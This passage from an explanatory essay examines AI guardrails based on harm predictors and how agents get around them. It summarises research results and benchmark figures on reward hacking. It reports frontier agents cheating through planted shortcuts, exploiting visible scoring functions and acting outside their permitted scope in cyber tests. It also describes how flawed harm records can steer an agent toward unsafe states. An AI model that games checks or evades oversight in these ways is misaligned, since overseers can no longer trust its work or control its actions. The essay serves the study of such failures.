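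The bound doesn't depend on how well the engineers behaved or how long the predictor watched them. More data help only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is slower than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare it to the trouble self-driving car makers have with road conditions nobody has seen before, despite enormous datasets.

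The theorem is about an idealized predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis, which no real system does. To test whether it matters in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty for straying from the predictions of Mixtral, an open language model that was close to the best of its time. Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviors, and the agent exploited this. They describe the result as "not catastrophic, but it is bad". The experiment supports most of the argument, but not the claim that near-optimal policies are simple to describe in practice, because the result would have been the same if that claim were false.

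How uncertainty affects a guardrail depends on which question the predictor answers. If the question is what a trusted person might do, such as "Might a careful engineer approve this?", uncertainty enlarges what the agent may do, so even an honest predictor could be a weak control. The same predictor could be a stronger control if the question is whether a plan causes harm, such as "Might this injure someone?", because uncertainty can raise the predicted harm and so restrict the agent. In either case, the developers would have to decide what to do with an uncertain answer.

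Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent would stay close to an imitator that asks for help when unsure, instead of to the ordinary predictor. The ideal version takes too much computation to run, and they could not test an approximation.

### Errors in the estimate of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a predictor that is asked about harm and may be wrong. They suppose that several theories of the world fit the evidence and that one of them is true. The average of the theories' forecasts can be too low if the true theory is outnumbered by theories that predict less harm. The predictor could use the most pessimistic forecast instead, but that forecast may come from a very implausible theory.

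The proposed solution is to multiply each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm it predicts, and adopt the forecast of the theory with the largest product. Suppose a theory that is 90 percent plausible puts the chance of a death from the new solvent at 0.1 percent, and a theory that is 10 percent plausible puts it at 20 percent. The weighted average is about 2.1 percent, so a rule that blocks plans above 5 percent would allow this one if it used the average. The products are 0.0009 and 0.02, so the cautious rule adopts the 20 percent forecast and blocks the plan. With enough independent data, this forecast is provably at least as high as the true theory's, provided the true theory was among the candidates from the start.

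The paper includes an experiment with a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose results it has to learn. The experiment is relevant to mistakes in estimating harm, since the agent's guardrail has to judge the risk of each choice from limited evidence. The definition of harm is given and only its likelihood is uncertain, so the experiment doesn't test a wrong definition.

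The paper describes how the two problems can combine. It splits the state of the world into a record of whether harm occurred and everything else. In some states that are hard to reach, the record is wrong. An agent penalized for recorded harm then has a reason to steer toward those states. A predictor that estimates the record correctly will rate such a plan as safe.

### How often current agents cheat

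Best-of-n sampling selects the highest-scoring output without any understanding of the task, but current AI agents can read their instructions, inspect their environment and notice how their work will be judged. Whether they exploit what they notice depends partly on their dispositions and varies greatly between models.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its tests, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December 2026. Gray Swan (2026) describes *reward hacking* as exploiting weaknesses in an objective or in the evaluation criteria to get a favorable result without completing the intended task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives reward hacking rates over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent. The rate was 4.1 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's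 Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also does private testing for AI developers, but says it pays for its public tests itself.

Even the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, is not negligible. Agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, according to the tracker's text, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An agent that cheated at that rate, independently each time, would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

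*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates with a different set of tests. In most of them, the agent receives a hard assignment in a context, such as an interview or a manager's assessment, that makes clear it should do its own work. The researchers plant a clue in the agent's files that leads to a forbidden shortcut, such as a colleague's submission. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to use the shortcut does, even if the attempt fails. The overall rate averages ten kinds of task, one of which instead measures how far an agent shifts its forecasts to please the user.

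The rates ran from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 75 percent. All three did better in Gray Swan's scenarios. A model's rate clearly depends on the task, the software it runs in and its instructions. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work task but in only 2 percent of board games. The rate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6 to 96.6 percent when Phan and colleagues ran it with general-purpose software instead of Meta's own. In a chess task, changing one sentence of the instructions made cheating much rarer.

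Telling agents not to cheat usually reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work. Agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs and opened the file in its next step.

On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less because they found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they found. A guardrail's harm definition that was safe enough with last year's agents may therefore not be safe with this year's, even if nobody has changed it.

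The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating attempts by every model in its cybersecurity tests. AISI counted only actions that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule, and it hadn't prompted any model to cheat. It treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. It warns that even if more capable models cheat no more often, they could find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm.

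Knowing the scoring rule seems to matter for AI agents, as it did for Colombian officials. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated more than 43 times as often on tasks where it could see the entire scoring function as on another set of tasks. The tasks differed in other ways too, so visibility may explain only part of the gap. METR also found that the models could tell that users wouldn't want this behavior, and disowned it when asked.

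These rates measure an agent's willingness to take a shortcut that somebody has deliberately provided. They give little evidence of how often an agent would find a loophole in a definition its designers believed to be sound. Phan and colleagues similarly write that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planned.

An honest agent can also exploit a flawed definition without cheating, like the one that dropped the company's ventilation to save money. Beaver wasn't cheating either when it preferred unsafe answers. The lowest rates suggest that training agents to be honest is at least partly possible. Such training would reduce deliberate exploitation but have little effect on exploitation that involves no cheating.

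### The untested combination

None of these experiments runs different optimizers against a trained, goal-free predictor with a deliberately flawed definition of harm. Gao and colleagues varied the search, but their scorer rated quality rather than harm, and its flaws came from limited size and data. Wachi and colleagues varied the search against a safety filter, but the search used independent drafts, and the filter's flaws weren't deliberate. The tests of agents use planted shortcuts but don't compare weak and strong search against the same definition.

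Scientist AI itself may not be ready for such a test. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the step that separates facts from claims in the training data, but they give no finished algorithm for it.

Researchers could learn a good deal from a simpler predictor trained on a fixed set of records, such as accident reports. They would write a harm definition, *H*, that omits an outcome the records contain. They would then submit plans produced in several ways: single drafts by people who have never seen *H*, the best of 10 or 1,000 drafts, and drafts by an agent that revises after each verdict, either with or without a copy of *H*. Another group of plans would come from an agent trained directly to avoid harm as *H* defines it, with no separate predictor. The researchers would count the harm that *H* omits in every group.

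The single drafts would show how much harm the flaw causes when nobody exploits it, and the agent trained on *H* would show how much difference the predictor's lack of goals makes. If 2 percent of single drafts caused the omitted harm, about 1,100 plans in each group would usually be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. Detecting a loophole that appears in one plan in 10,000 would take a far larger study, or testers who went looking for it.
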